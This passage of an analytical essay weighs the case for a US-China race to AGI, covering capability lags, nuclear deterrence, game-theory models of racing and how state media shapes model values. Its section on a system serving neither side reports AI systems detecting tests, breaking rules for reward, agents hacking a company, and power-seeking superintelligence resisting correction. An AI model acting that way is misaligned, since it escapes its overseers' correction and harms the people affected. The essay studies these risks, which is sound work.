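Most of these leaks happened because companies published their work or sold access to it. If an American lab kept its best model for its own research, nobody could question the model through fake accounts, and competitors might not find out which ideas had worked. The past few years are therefore a poor guide to the secretive national project that Aschenbrenner proposed. Rivals could still hire away researchers or steal the model. Arbel and Tokson think that many AI companies could not keep out hackers backed by a capable state, and mention at least one known theft of a major company's data.

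Arbel and Tokson also name two technologies that have not leaked much: extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on advanced chips, and stealth aircraft. The leaders in both have stayed ahead for decades. Arbel and Tokson attribute this to the huge investment and industrial capacity required, and to manufacturing skills that engineers learn on the job and can't easily write down. They say AI advances, by contrast, spread through papers, public access to models and job offers.

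This distinction helps Arbel and Tokson's case less than they suggest, because AI runs on chips made with those lithography machines. They argue that o1 shifted the contest from chips and capital towards algorithms, where Chinese labs could innovate. That may have been true in 2025. If AI systems did most of the research, however, how many artificial researchers a country could run would depend on its chips, and a rival with fewer chips might still fall behind even if it had stolen every idea. Arbel and Tokson accept that a sustainable lead may depend on chips, data centres and electricity, but a government can pursue such a lead without telling its AI labs to hurry.

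### How far behind the followers are

Every model at the top of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, ranging from four to 14. Many newer estimates compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed models, which only their developers control. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so these estimates are a rough guide to the gap between the countries.

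Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several such estimates. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the gap on cyber tasks has narrowed since most of 2025, when it was 6 to 10 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
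| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, average since 2023 | 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, October 2025 | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, May 2026 | about 8 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, cyber tasks, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

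Much of the variation probably comes from the tests. CAISI and AISI both examined DeepSeek V4 Pro, but AISI looked only at cyber tasks. The WeirdML team found that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. Some of that difference may be spurious, because people who run private tests on Chinese models sometimes use outside hosting companies, which may run the models badly.

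Claims that China has caught up deserve some caution. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), Moonshot's own results put Kimi K3 ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks when it was released in July 2026, but Moonshot chose the benchmarks. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index for the claim that the gap has largely closed. China could still be several months behind, because two models can get similar scores even if one came out half a year earlier.

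All these figures describe models that outsiders can test. If American labs have much better models in-house, the real gap is larger. Four to eight months still seems a reasonable estimate of the gap between public models, and the figures give little support for the claim that this gap is vanishing or growing.

### What a few months would buy

The value of such a lead depends on how AI progresses over time. Since September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's index has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The four-month gap in 2026 corresponds to 8 points, which would take almost seven months to gain at 14 points a year. The leading models had therefore probably just made an unusually large jump, and the four-month figure may understate how far behind the followers are.

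If progress stays steady, China will match today's best American capabilities within a year. In the meantime, American companies earn more, and American agencies have a head start on finding security flaws in their own software. But armed forces usually take years to field new equipment, so most of a lead this short would be gone before a weapon based on it reached the troops.

Hacking is quicker, but attackers don't always need the best model. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, made by Zhipu (also called Z.ai), could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A better model elsewhere protects those users only if somebody uses it to get the fixes out faster.

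If AI progress accelerated itself, the same lead of a few months would be worth much more. Suppose capability can be measured on a scale where it doubles every four months. At that steady exponential rate, a rival four months behind always has half the leader's capability. The leader pulls further ahead in relative terms only if the doublings come faster and faster.

Now suppose the leader's next doublings take four months, two months, one month and two weeks, and that the rival follows the same sequence four months later. When the leader finishes its first doubling, it is ahead by two to one. Three and a half months later, it is ahead by more than eight to one. The rival is still four months behind, but the leader made most of its progress in those four months.

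Arbel and Tokson reply that, unless self-improvement brings exponential returns, competitors will catch up soon after their own systems begin to improve themselves. In this example the rival catches up even with faster growth, because the doublings have to stop somewhere and it reaches the same limit four months after the leader. (A rival with fewer chips might take much longer.) So acceleration gives the leader a limited time, possibly a short one, to do something irreversible, without which even a very large lead could disappear.

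So far there is little sign of this kind of acceleration. American labs already use their models heavily in research, and if progress were feeding on itself strongly, Epoch AI's line should bend upwards, but it has been straight since the first reasoning models. That is decent evidence against a runaway process in 2026, but weaker evidence about later years. AI assistance may so far have only offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, in which case the line could stay straight until AI systems did nearly all the research themselves. A point near the top of the index also may not be worth the same as one lower down.

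### Whether a lead could overcome nuclear weapons

Even if the United States got far ahead in AI, China would still have nuclear weapons, and Fearon thinks this is enough to prevent conquest. A state that can destroy some of an attacker's cities is dangerous to invade, however good the attacker's drones are. North Korea's economy is tiny next to America's, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion.

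To escape this, the leader would have to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in one strike or be able to stop nearly all of them from arriving. A disarming strike means finding submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles and hitting them at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody can rehearse the operation against the real target. Fearon can't see how even an AGI could reliably estimate its chance of success.

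The threatened state could also make the task harder by adding decoys and disconnecting more of its command systems from outside networks. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, an idea Fearon credits to Andrew Lim. A perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb that arrived by another route, and Fearon notes that smugglers get huge volumes of drugs into countries that try hard to keep them out.

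He compares great-power conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the prize. He compares conflict since then to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state defending its survival can therefore outbid a stronger one that wants something less vital. On this view, AI superiority is worth much less than it would have been in 1900.

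Proponents can answer that this underrates superintelligence, which might find methods no human has thought of. Fearon calls the extreme form of this reply "AGI Calvinball", after a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. He admits he has no answer to an AGI that could brainwash or extort a country's leaders. But if we assume AGI could do anything physics allows, we cannot show that any defence policy would work, and it becomes hard to discuss policy at all.

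A better reply is that decoys and new submarine bases take years, while the leader in an accelerating race might need only months. Fearon accepts that time lags matter, at least in conventional war, and that a state might gain a great deal in the short run if it could find every intrusion in its own systems while disabling the enemy's command networks. So the less time the threatened state has to adapt, the weaker his argument is and the stronger the case for dominance. Even if that state had no time, an American president would have to risk losing several cities on an untested plan, and it is hard to imagine many who would.

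Nuclear deterrence also protects mainly the countries that have nuclear weapons. Fearon expects AGI to help armies take territory from states without them, or land that a nuclear power considers marginal. His example is China using better targeting to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. A lead in AI could therefore matter a great deal to Taiwan while leaving both the United States and China safe from invasion. That is a serious stake, though smaller than permanent rule over the world.

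Leaders might not share Fearon's confidence. In the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AGI, and Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, warns that a state which expects to lose its deterrent may feel it must strike first. If they are right, a lead that could never disarm China might still provoke a war with it. Sarah Kreps is more favourable to racing because she thinks the most dangerous period is the long, uncertain one before AGI, when each side has to guess how close the other is. She concludes that a faster and more transparent race could be safer. But a government that believed in a decisive advantage would have strong reasons to hide how close it was to AGI.

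### Power through adoption

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks that who invents the best AI matters less than how widely a country adopts it. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that past industrial revolutions lifted some countries above others because those countries spread new technologies through their whole economies. Before the First World War, for example, German firms led the world in chemicals, but the United States, with its many mechanical engineers and wide use of machine tools, overtook Britain as the leading industrial power.

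According to the theory, a general-purpose technology does little for a country's productivity while only a few famous companies use it. Ordinary firms have to rebuild their work around it, which takes many competent engineers, most of whom never invent anything. In *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of the book, Wellisz (2024) lists education and training systems that produce a large pool of engineering skills among the investments needed, and stresses that no single country can monopolise a technology like AI. In Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025), Ding applies the theory to the rivalry between the United States and China.

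Several American policy researchers have reached similar conclusions. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) recommends preparing for a "diffusion marathon" instead of a sprint to AGI. Kahl and Mitre's *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* counts at least five races with China, including those to integrate AI into the economy and into national security organisations.

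Ding's book judged the United States better placed than China, because its computer scientists and AI specialists work in more parts of the economy. Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) argues that China may already be years ahead in putting AI into factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. Both could be right, since the number of ports that use AI today is a poor guide to how many firms will have the staff to use it in ten years.

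If Ding is right, a six-month delay at the frontier does a country very little harm. Adoption takes decades, and a factory can start with last year's model, even one that a foreign company has published for free. Money would do more good in technical colleges, power lines and help for small firms than in another giant training run. Safety rules might even speed adoption, because hospitals and banks are slow to adopt systems they don't trust.

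Ding's theory is weaker when applied to AGI, because his evidence comes from technologies that people had to be trained to install, such as electric motors. An AGI might do much of the engineering work itself, in which case a shortage of engineers would not slow a country down very much. The theory also explains which economies grow faster over a generation, and is less useful for judging a military advantage that lasts eight months. People who expect superintelligence soon can therefore accept Ding's account of steam and electricity and still disagree with him about AI.

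In *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, Webster (2025) argues that the United States should go all-out to get AGI if it is imminent, but avoid overbuilding if AI resembles the dot-com bubble. However, a government has to choose before it knows which forecast is true. Trained engineers and a bigger electricity grid would keep most of their value even if AGI came late. A crash programme would lose much of its justification in that case, or if the knowledge leaked or China's submarines stayed hidden.

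## When the risk of racing outweighs the risk of losing

Even if AGI is imminent and whoever builds it first will dominate everyone else, racing could be a mistake. People who hurry make more errors, and an error in building a superintelligence might be impossible to correct. Premise 3 is that the danger of racing is smaller than the danger of losing. Testing it means comparing the two dangers, which requires some view of how much worse a rival's victory would be than one's own.

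### A model of cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) uses a short mathematical model to study the risk of racing. Later papers still build on this model. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random level of capability, between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so every precaution slows it down. The team with the highest score finishes first. If that team chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working as intended and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. The other teams' precautions make no difference, because only the first AI counts.

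In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team's payoff is 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. They call e "enmity", and it measures how much less a team values a rival's success than its own. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. The model excludes values above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

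Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team is ahead of the second by 0.25, and the value gap is 0.5. The second team can win only by taking at least 0.25 less care than the leader. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the second team would have to drop to 0.25 to win, giving it a 25 percent chance of an outcome worth 1. Letting the leader win gives it a 50 percent chance of an outcome worth 0.5. Both options are worth 0.25, so the second team gains nothing by undercutting the leader. If the leader took any more care, undercutting it would be the better option. The leader therefore stays at 0.5 and has a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster.

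This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the value gap, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.25, the chance of disaster is 75 percent if the value gap is 1 and zero if it is 0.25. The risk is higher in the first case because the teams mind losing more, even though no team in the model is reckless or misjudges the danger.

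Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know no team's capability, including their own. If there are n teams and the largest possible capability is μ, teams without any capability information choose a safety level of μ/(en). A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses x/(en − e + 1). Both safety levels are capped at 1. For two teams, these safety levels produce the following chances of disaster.

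| μ | Value gap | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

When μ is larger, capability matters more and cutting corners helps less, so the risk falls. Surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak, or that its rival is close, has a reason to cut corners, while a team without this information can't tell whether doing so would help. Knowing every team's capability can still be safer than knowing only one's own, as in the second row. The model therefore only partly supports Sarah Kreps's argument, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that a more transparent race could be safer.

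In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers were close to the safest case, because nobody knew how hard AI would be or which approach would work. That is much less true now that labs compare their models on dozens of benchmarks. Going from two teams to five also raises the chance of disaster, from 42 to 67 percent when μ is 1, the value gap is 0.5 and teams have full information. That is a reason not to treat the United States as a single team when several American companies are racing each other.

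These percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that each unit of safety always reduces speed by one unit and that teams cannot negotiate or wait. The model's more useful result is that a smaller value gap always lowers the risk.

### How large the value gap has to be

A simpler calculation shows how the value gap affects the choice to race. Its numbers are invented for illustration and do not come from any of the papers. Suppose the chance of catastrophe, d, is 5 percent if two rivals both hold back and 15 percent if either races. A side that races alone has an 80 percent chance of winning, and one that holds back alone has 20 percent. Otherwise each has 50 percent. If p is a side's chance of winning, a policy is worth

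(1 − d)(1 − e(1 − p)).

Whether to race depends on two factors, the chance of avoiding catastrophe and the value of the outcome if catastrophe is avoided, taking into account that the rival may have won.

| Policy | Chance of catastrophe | Own chance of winning | Worth if e = 0.5 | Worth if e = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race alone | 15% | 80% | 0.765 | 0.816 |
| Both hold back | 5% | 50% | 0.7125 | 0.855 |
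| Both race | 15% | 50% | 0.6375 | 0.765 |
| Hold back alone | 15% | 20% | 0.51 | 0.714 |

With a value gap of 0.5, racing is better whatever the rival does, but both sides end up worse off than if they had both held back, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. With a value gap of 0.2, racing is better if the rival races and holding back is better if the rival holds back, which makes it a trust dilemma. The game changes from one to the other at a value gap of about 0.33.

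The values premise therefore determines which game the two sides are playing. Two American officials could agree on every fact about the technology and China's plans. If one thinks a Chinese victory would be half as bad as a catastrophe and the other thinks it would be a fifth as bad, they will disagree about whether to race against a rival that is holding back.

The switching point rises with the danger of racing. If racing brings a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, the switching point is a value gap of about 0.17. At 30 percent, it is about 0.75. Above roughly 41 percent, racing against a rival that holds back is a mistake even if the rival's victory would be as bad as a catastrophe.

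The value gap also depends on how long the winner's power lasts. Suppose Chinese domination would be as bad as a catastrophe, but a Chinese victory would lead to it only 24 percent of the time, as in the earlier four-step example. If losing did no other harm, the value gap would be 0.24, which is below the switching point in the original example. Losing would presumably do some other harm, to trade or to Taiwan's security, so the real figure would be higher. But a value gap near 1 requires a bleak view of the rival and a strong belief that victory would bring lasting dominance.

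The least certain figure is the extra risk from racing. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also assume a 15 percent chance of catastrophe from racing. They base it on surveys of AI researchers, including one of more than 2,700 in which between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of extremely bad outcomes. But those figures are about advanced AI in general, so they don't show how much of the danger would go away if governments slowed down, which the comparison requires.

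### Being overtaken, war and loss of control

In their October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers of a race. The most familiar is that the United States might lose it. At most one country can come first, and a government that starts a race may provoke a competitor that would otherwise have held back. With a value gap of 0.5, racing alone is worth 0.765 in the illustration. If the rival responds by racing too, that falls to 0.6375, which is less than if both sides had held back.

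The second danger is war. Military AI shortens the time for decisions in a crisis, and a race would speed up its development. Rendall and colleagues worry that a government might then let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Several nations have given assurances that they won't, but the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating the decision. Automation might also appeal to weaker states that are falling behind. A government could also enter a confrontation without knowing that hidden cyberattacks had already compromised its systems, so both sides would expect to win.

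A state that feared its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might attack first. Rendall and colleagues give good reasons to doubt this. Leaders are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a leader going to war with a nuclear power over seemingly harmless activity in a data centre. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think a government would be most tempted to attack if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

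*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) assumes for the sake of argument that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. A rival would then see an American project as a threat to its survival and might launch a limited attack to stop it. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid a serious risk of war: the rival might not know what superintelligence would mean, the Americans might hide their progress, or the rival might believe it could win the race. If the rival doesn't know, they say, the United States has no one to race against. They think secrecy is unlikely to work for a project that needs so many chips and so much electricity. If the rival believes it could win, the race is close and the United States could easily lose.

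Espionage adds to the risk of racing. If China can steal the model, faster American development also speeds up China's, and if it can't, an attack is one of its few remaining options. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the assumptions used to justify racing imply that it is self-defeating.

The first of their three cases is weaker than they suggest. A government might race because its rival has not yet understood what is at stake and could catch up later, as Aschenbrenner argued in 2024. A sprint might succeed before the rival reacted, but it would probably also alert the rival to the stakes.

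Katzke and Futerman make a stronger argument about the third danger, loss of control. They say that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage only if it improved very suddenly, because rivals would keep up or intervene if progress were gradual. But a sudden jump would also leave the least time to learn to control the system. Anyone who believes that being first brings lasting power therefore has more reason than most to fear an accident. In the illustration, this belief might raise the value gap from 0.24 to 0.7 and the chance that racing causes catastrophe from 15 to 30 percent. Racing alone would still be worse than mutual restraint.

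Proponents of racing can answer that slowing down would not help much, because alignment research needs the strongest models. Researchers have to study capable systems to find out how they fail, and they hope that such systems will do much of the safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reply that racing leaves researchers less time to use each model for safety work. If racing doubles the pace of progress, a more capable system replaces each model in half the time. Competition would also push companies to assign both people and AI systems to developing new capabilities instead of safety research.

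They add that much safety research consists of testing whether models are dangerous, and that finding a dangerous one is of little use if the race keeps everyone from stopping. The logic seems right to me, though how much it matters depends on whether the labs would stop even without a race.

They also point out that alignment would not stop a preventive war or keep someone from misusing an obedient system. Those problems require laws and negotiations, which take time however good the AI is.

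### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Critics of racing often say that these dangers turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman give each side 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a government should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than one-in-nine likely to do the same, so they argue that an agreement could work even if the checks on it were far from perfect.

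That conclusion depends heavily on the figure of 10. In the illustration with a value gap of 0.2, also a trust dilemma, a government would need to be about 57 percent confident in its rival. Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing is rational. In it, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad. A government that cares mainly about its own survival would then go ahead.

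Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a lone racer gets 4 and a lone holdout gets 0. They then lower the payoff for both racing from 2 to 1 because of the dangers of a race, and the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3 because they doubt that winning brings dominance. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

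That is true only in the strict sense. With the revised numbers, racing is never worse than holding back and is better if the rival races, so a government with any doubt about its rival would still race. This gap in the argument is easy to fill, because a lone racer also runs some of the risks of haste, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not lower its payoff to reflect them. Any such reduction would bring the payoff below 3 and produce a trust dilemma.

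They take no position on whether a country should race if its rival is certain to. They consider such certainty unrealistic, partly because one side's restraint makes the other less likely to race. In the illustration, racing is always the best response to a racing rival, but only because a second racer adds no danger. If the chance of catastrophe rose to 25 percent when both raced, a side with a value gap below about 0.33 would do better to hold back even if its rival raced.

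Roussel and colleagues consider a catastrophe worse than any defeat, which makes sense if it means human extinction. They find four possible situations, depending on how much the two governments fear catastrophe. If both fear it enough, both pause. If they fear it less, both race, especially when they are nearly level. In between, there may be a trust dilemma, or the leader may pause while the follower races to overtake it. Americans should worry most about being overtaken during a pause, since the United States is ahead. Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest, but concede that the room for one currently appears limited. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe.

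RAND researchers have also modelled the problem. According to Roussel and colleagues, Abraham, Kavner and Moon combine the two kinds of dilemma in one model in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, and include the returns that states earn from AI before AGI arrives. Those returns matter because holding back may mean giving up income now to avoid a still uncertain danger. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

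The critics' agreement is weaker evidence than the number of papers suggests, because Leonard Dung wrote or co-wrote three of them. The models are also better at showing what follows from a set of payoffs than what the payoffs are. Still, they refute the claim that a race must be a prisoner's dilemma. Anyone who says a particular race is one has to defend specific estimates of how dangerous racing is and how much better winning is than losing.

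### A system that serves neither side

In all of these models, a catastrophe is equally bad whichever country causes it. This is a serious objection to the values premise, because American values can shape what follows an American victory only if Americans control the winning system.

Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding the behaviour they want. Rendall and colleagues explain that this shows developers what a system does but largely not why. Many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training but very different behaviour afterwards. Testing doesn't fully solve the problem, since the strongest systems can often tell when people are testing them. Some systems also knowingly break rules to get a reward. Rendall and colleagues cite the investigations into the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

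A superintelligence with the wrong goal could harm people without hating them. More power and resources would help it achieve almost any goal, and it might take resources that people need. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with an engineer whose hydroelectric project floods an anthill. The harm would be the same whichever country had built the superintelligence.

Nobody knows how likely we are to lose control of AI, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on it. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 percent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. But the objection holds even if the probability of losing control is fairly low, because the value gap matters only if people keep control.

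A proponent could reply that misalignment comes in degrees, and that a slightly misaligned American system might still respect elections and free speech more than a Chinese one would. This is plausible for mild failures, but less so for a superintelligence that resists correction, because its makers could no longer fix even small errors.

A better reply is that democracies would take more care, so an American victory would make a catastrophe less likely. The National Security Commission on AI made a similar claim about military testing in Russia and China. But racing takes away this advantage. Suppose an American system has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if its makers take their time and 15 percent if they hurry, while a Chinese system has a 15 percent chance either way. If the Americans hurry, they lose the ten-percentage-point safety advantage they would have had by taking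 their time.

### Spending a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner answers that a country should race first and slow down later. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". The United States could give up some of its lead to do extra alignment work at the most dangerous point, when AI systems were rapidly improving each other. A country that was only just ahead would have too little lead to do this. The United States could then oversee an international safety regime from its position of strength.

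The model by Armstrong and colleagues supports part of the arms-race argument. When all competitors know each other's capabilities, a larger lead makes the winner safer, and a lead as large as the value gap removes the risk altogether. A government worried about misalignment therefore has reason to care who is ahead.

The benefit in the model, though, comes from the size of the lead, and a country can increase its lead without hurrying, by protecting its AI models from theft or restricting its rival's access to chips. If it increases its lead by skipping tests, it takes the risk now in order to be more careful later. It may also reach the dangerous point sooner, with less safety research done.

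Slowing down also requires someone who controls the lead and is willing to give some of it up. If American models are seven months ahead of Chinese ones but the best American company is only one month ahead of the next, that company cannot pause for six months without falling behind its American rival. Aschenbrenner's proposed national project would deal with this by putting the work under one authority. Without such a project, the government would have to make the companies slow down together.

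Rendall and colleagues doubt that the government would want to, because, they write, the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be properly aligned. They also object that Aschenbrenner seems to assume that China would not start a war before the Americans finished, and that the United States could then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable losses.

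Katzke and Futerman see a conflict between a large lead and peace. If the rival refrains from attacking because it expects to win, the race must be close, so the Americans have no extra time for safety. If the Americans are far ahead, they have that time, but the rival has more reason to attack. This probably overstates the conflict, since a nuclear-armed country has good reasons not to attack another even when it is losing the race. Still, a lead that gives one country time for safety can look like a threat to everyone else.

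Hegseth's reply is that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". This may be true for many military systems, since an army that waits for perfect software will never get it. An army may be better off with software that plans supply routes than without it, for example, even if the software makes occasional mistakes, and soldiers can correct them.

The reply gets weaker as people hand more authority to AI. Arbel and Tokson expect military competition to push commanders into delegating too much to AI because it is faster than they are. They note that Russia and Ukraine already use drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission. The comparison is different in kind for a superintelligence, because people might be unable to correct a mistake. Arbel and Tokson compare deploying one before solving alignment to stockpiling nuclear weapons before working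 out how to prevent accidental detonation. So Hegseth may be right about supply software, but it doesn't follow that the same reasoning applies to superintelligence.

Moving slowly also has a downside that has nothing to do with China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that aligned AGI could help cure diseases and raise incomes, and that getting these benefits earlier would be better. People who would otherwise have lived may die during a delay. This is a fair reason not to delay for long without good cause. But the benefits depend on the system working as intended, so they are a reason to reach safe AGI soon rather than to reach it before anyone else.

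### Playing out the race

No one has observed a race to superintelligence, so some researchers have asked people to act one out. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 games of Intelligence Rising between September 2020 and July 2024 and described them in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Players take the roles of the American and Chinese governments and of companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, and compete to develop AI that would transform the world.

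In the games, companies stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally. Players usually formed an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. The theft of models or research secrets was among the most common events. Teams also often reached transformative AI at the same time, so nobody won outright. Players made agreements to slow down, but struggled to trust each other and often cheated. Even so, the good outcomes almost always required coordination.

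Katzke and Futerman cite these games as evidence that a country falling behind might start a war, but the evidence is weak. Players lose nothing in real life by bombing a data centre, and may do it to make the game more interesting. The designers built the game around a race, partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, so it can hardly show that governments would choose to race or how dangerous racing would be. The findings also come from the recollections of three facilitators, who ran the games and helped to interpret them. Because all 43 games had similar rules and the same facilitators, their results are not independent.

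Role-play is more useful for finding problems that planners have overlooked. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises in which participants work through an AI crisis with a simulated National Security Advisor. Participants may notice, for example, that an agreement doesn't cover what happens after one side gets transformative AI.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who ran Intelligence Rising, say that last question made them more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially if an agreement guaranteed the autonomy of Western states. Such a guarantee would reduce the value gap without either side changing its values, provided the winner kept its word once nobody could force it to.

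## Whether American and Chinese models hold different values

Models of racing treat the value gap as a given number for each side. People who make the arms-race argument need a reason to think that number is large, and a popular one is that a country's values end up in its AI systems. OpenAI relied on this idea in its comments on the AI Action Plan. For the idea to be true, an AI system only has to favour some answers and actions over others fairly reliably; it need not believe anything. Researchers can already test for this by putting the same questions to American and Chinese systems.

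People often confuse three things that such tests measure: which subjects a model refuses to discuss, what moral judgements it makes, and how safely it behaves when somebody tries to misuse it. A model can be strict about one and lax about another.

### How values get into a model

Developers first train a language model to predict a vast amount of text, mostly from the web, and it picks up opinions from that text along with grammar and facts. In *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched a public collection of Chinese-language training text for articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent, shared long passages with such articles, 41 times the number that came from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions, the share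 reached 24 percent.

Waight and colleagues tested whether such text matters by further training Llama 2, an open-weight American model, on scripted Chinese news. After 6,400 articles, almost 80 percent of its Chinese-language answers about China's government were more favourable than the original model's. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the model retrained on 64,000 articles described China as a democracy.

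Text can therefore carry a government's views into models, including those built in other countries. Waight and colleagues gave American commercial models the first half of phrases typical of Chinese state media, and the models completed 3 to almost 10 percent of them correctly. Foreign text also influences Chinese models. About half of the text on the web is in English, according to an estimate that Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) cite in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, so a Chinese company that wants enough training text will probably use a lot of foreign writing.

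Next, people compare the model's answers, and the developer trains it to give the kind they prefer. A common standard is that answers should be helpful, honest and harmless. Haslett and colleagues suspect that the emphasis on avoiding harm pushes models towards American moral views, because Americans in their data put more weight on avoiding harm than Chinese people did. Chinese companies that copy this method may also copy some of these values. They could also pick them up by training on the answers of American models, which Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of doing.

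Developers also write rules for their models. They can train a model to follow the rules or put them in a system prompt, a set of instructions the model receives before each conversation. Companies in the same country can write very different rules and make very different mistakes with them. Elon Musk's company xAI admitted that a change to the software behind its chatbot Grok had steered it towards a particular political topic. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people after users complained about historically inaccurate ones.

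A company can also run separate software that blocks questions or answers. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, found that Baidu's Ernie Bot sometimes told users to change the topic and then erased the conversation. A filter like this is part of the company's own service, so someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home avoids the filter but still gets whatever the company trained into the model.

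### What the two governments require

A government can influence each of these steps by law, and China's does. Its Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites subversion, encourages separatism or harms the nation's image. Companies must use lawful training data and must screen and retrain their models to prevent illegal content.

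A company that wants to offer the public a service capable of shaping opinion or mobilising people must first complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*. The regulator also checks the models' answers. Pan and Xu cite a Carnegie Endowment account of audits in which the regulator's specialists looked for a high rate of "appropriate responses" to politically sensitive questions. After a campaign in 2025, the regulator reported that the company Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that another company, 360, had got better at blocking sensitive political content. The regulator can fine or shut down companies that don't comply.

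The American order of July 2025 applies only to what the federal government buys. In *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), President Trump tells agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and says the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market. His demand for neutrality is not entirely neutral, because it singles out one side's ideas. The only "ideological dogma" he names is diversity, equity and inclusion, under which he lists ideas such as unconscious bias and systemic racism.

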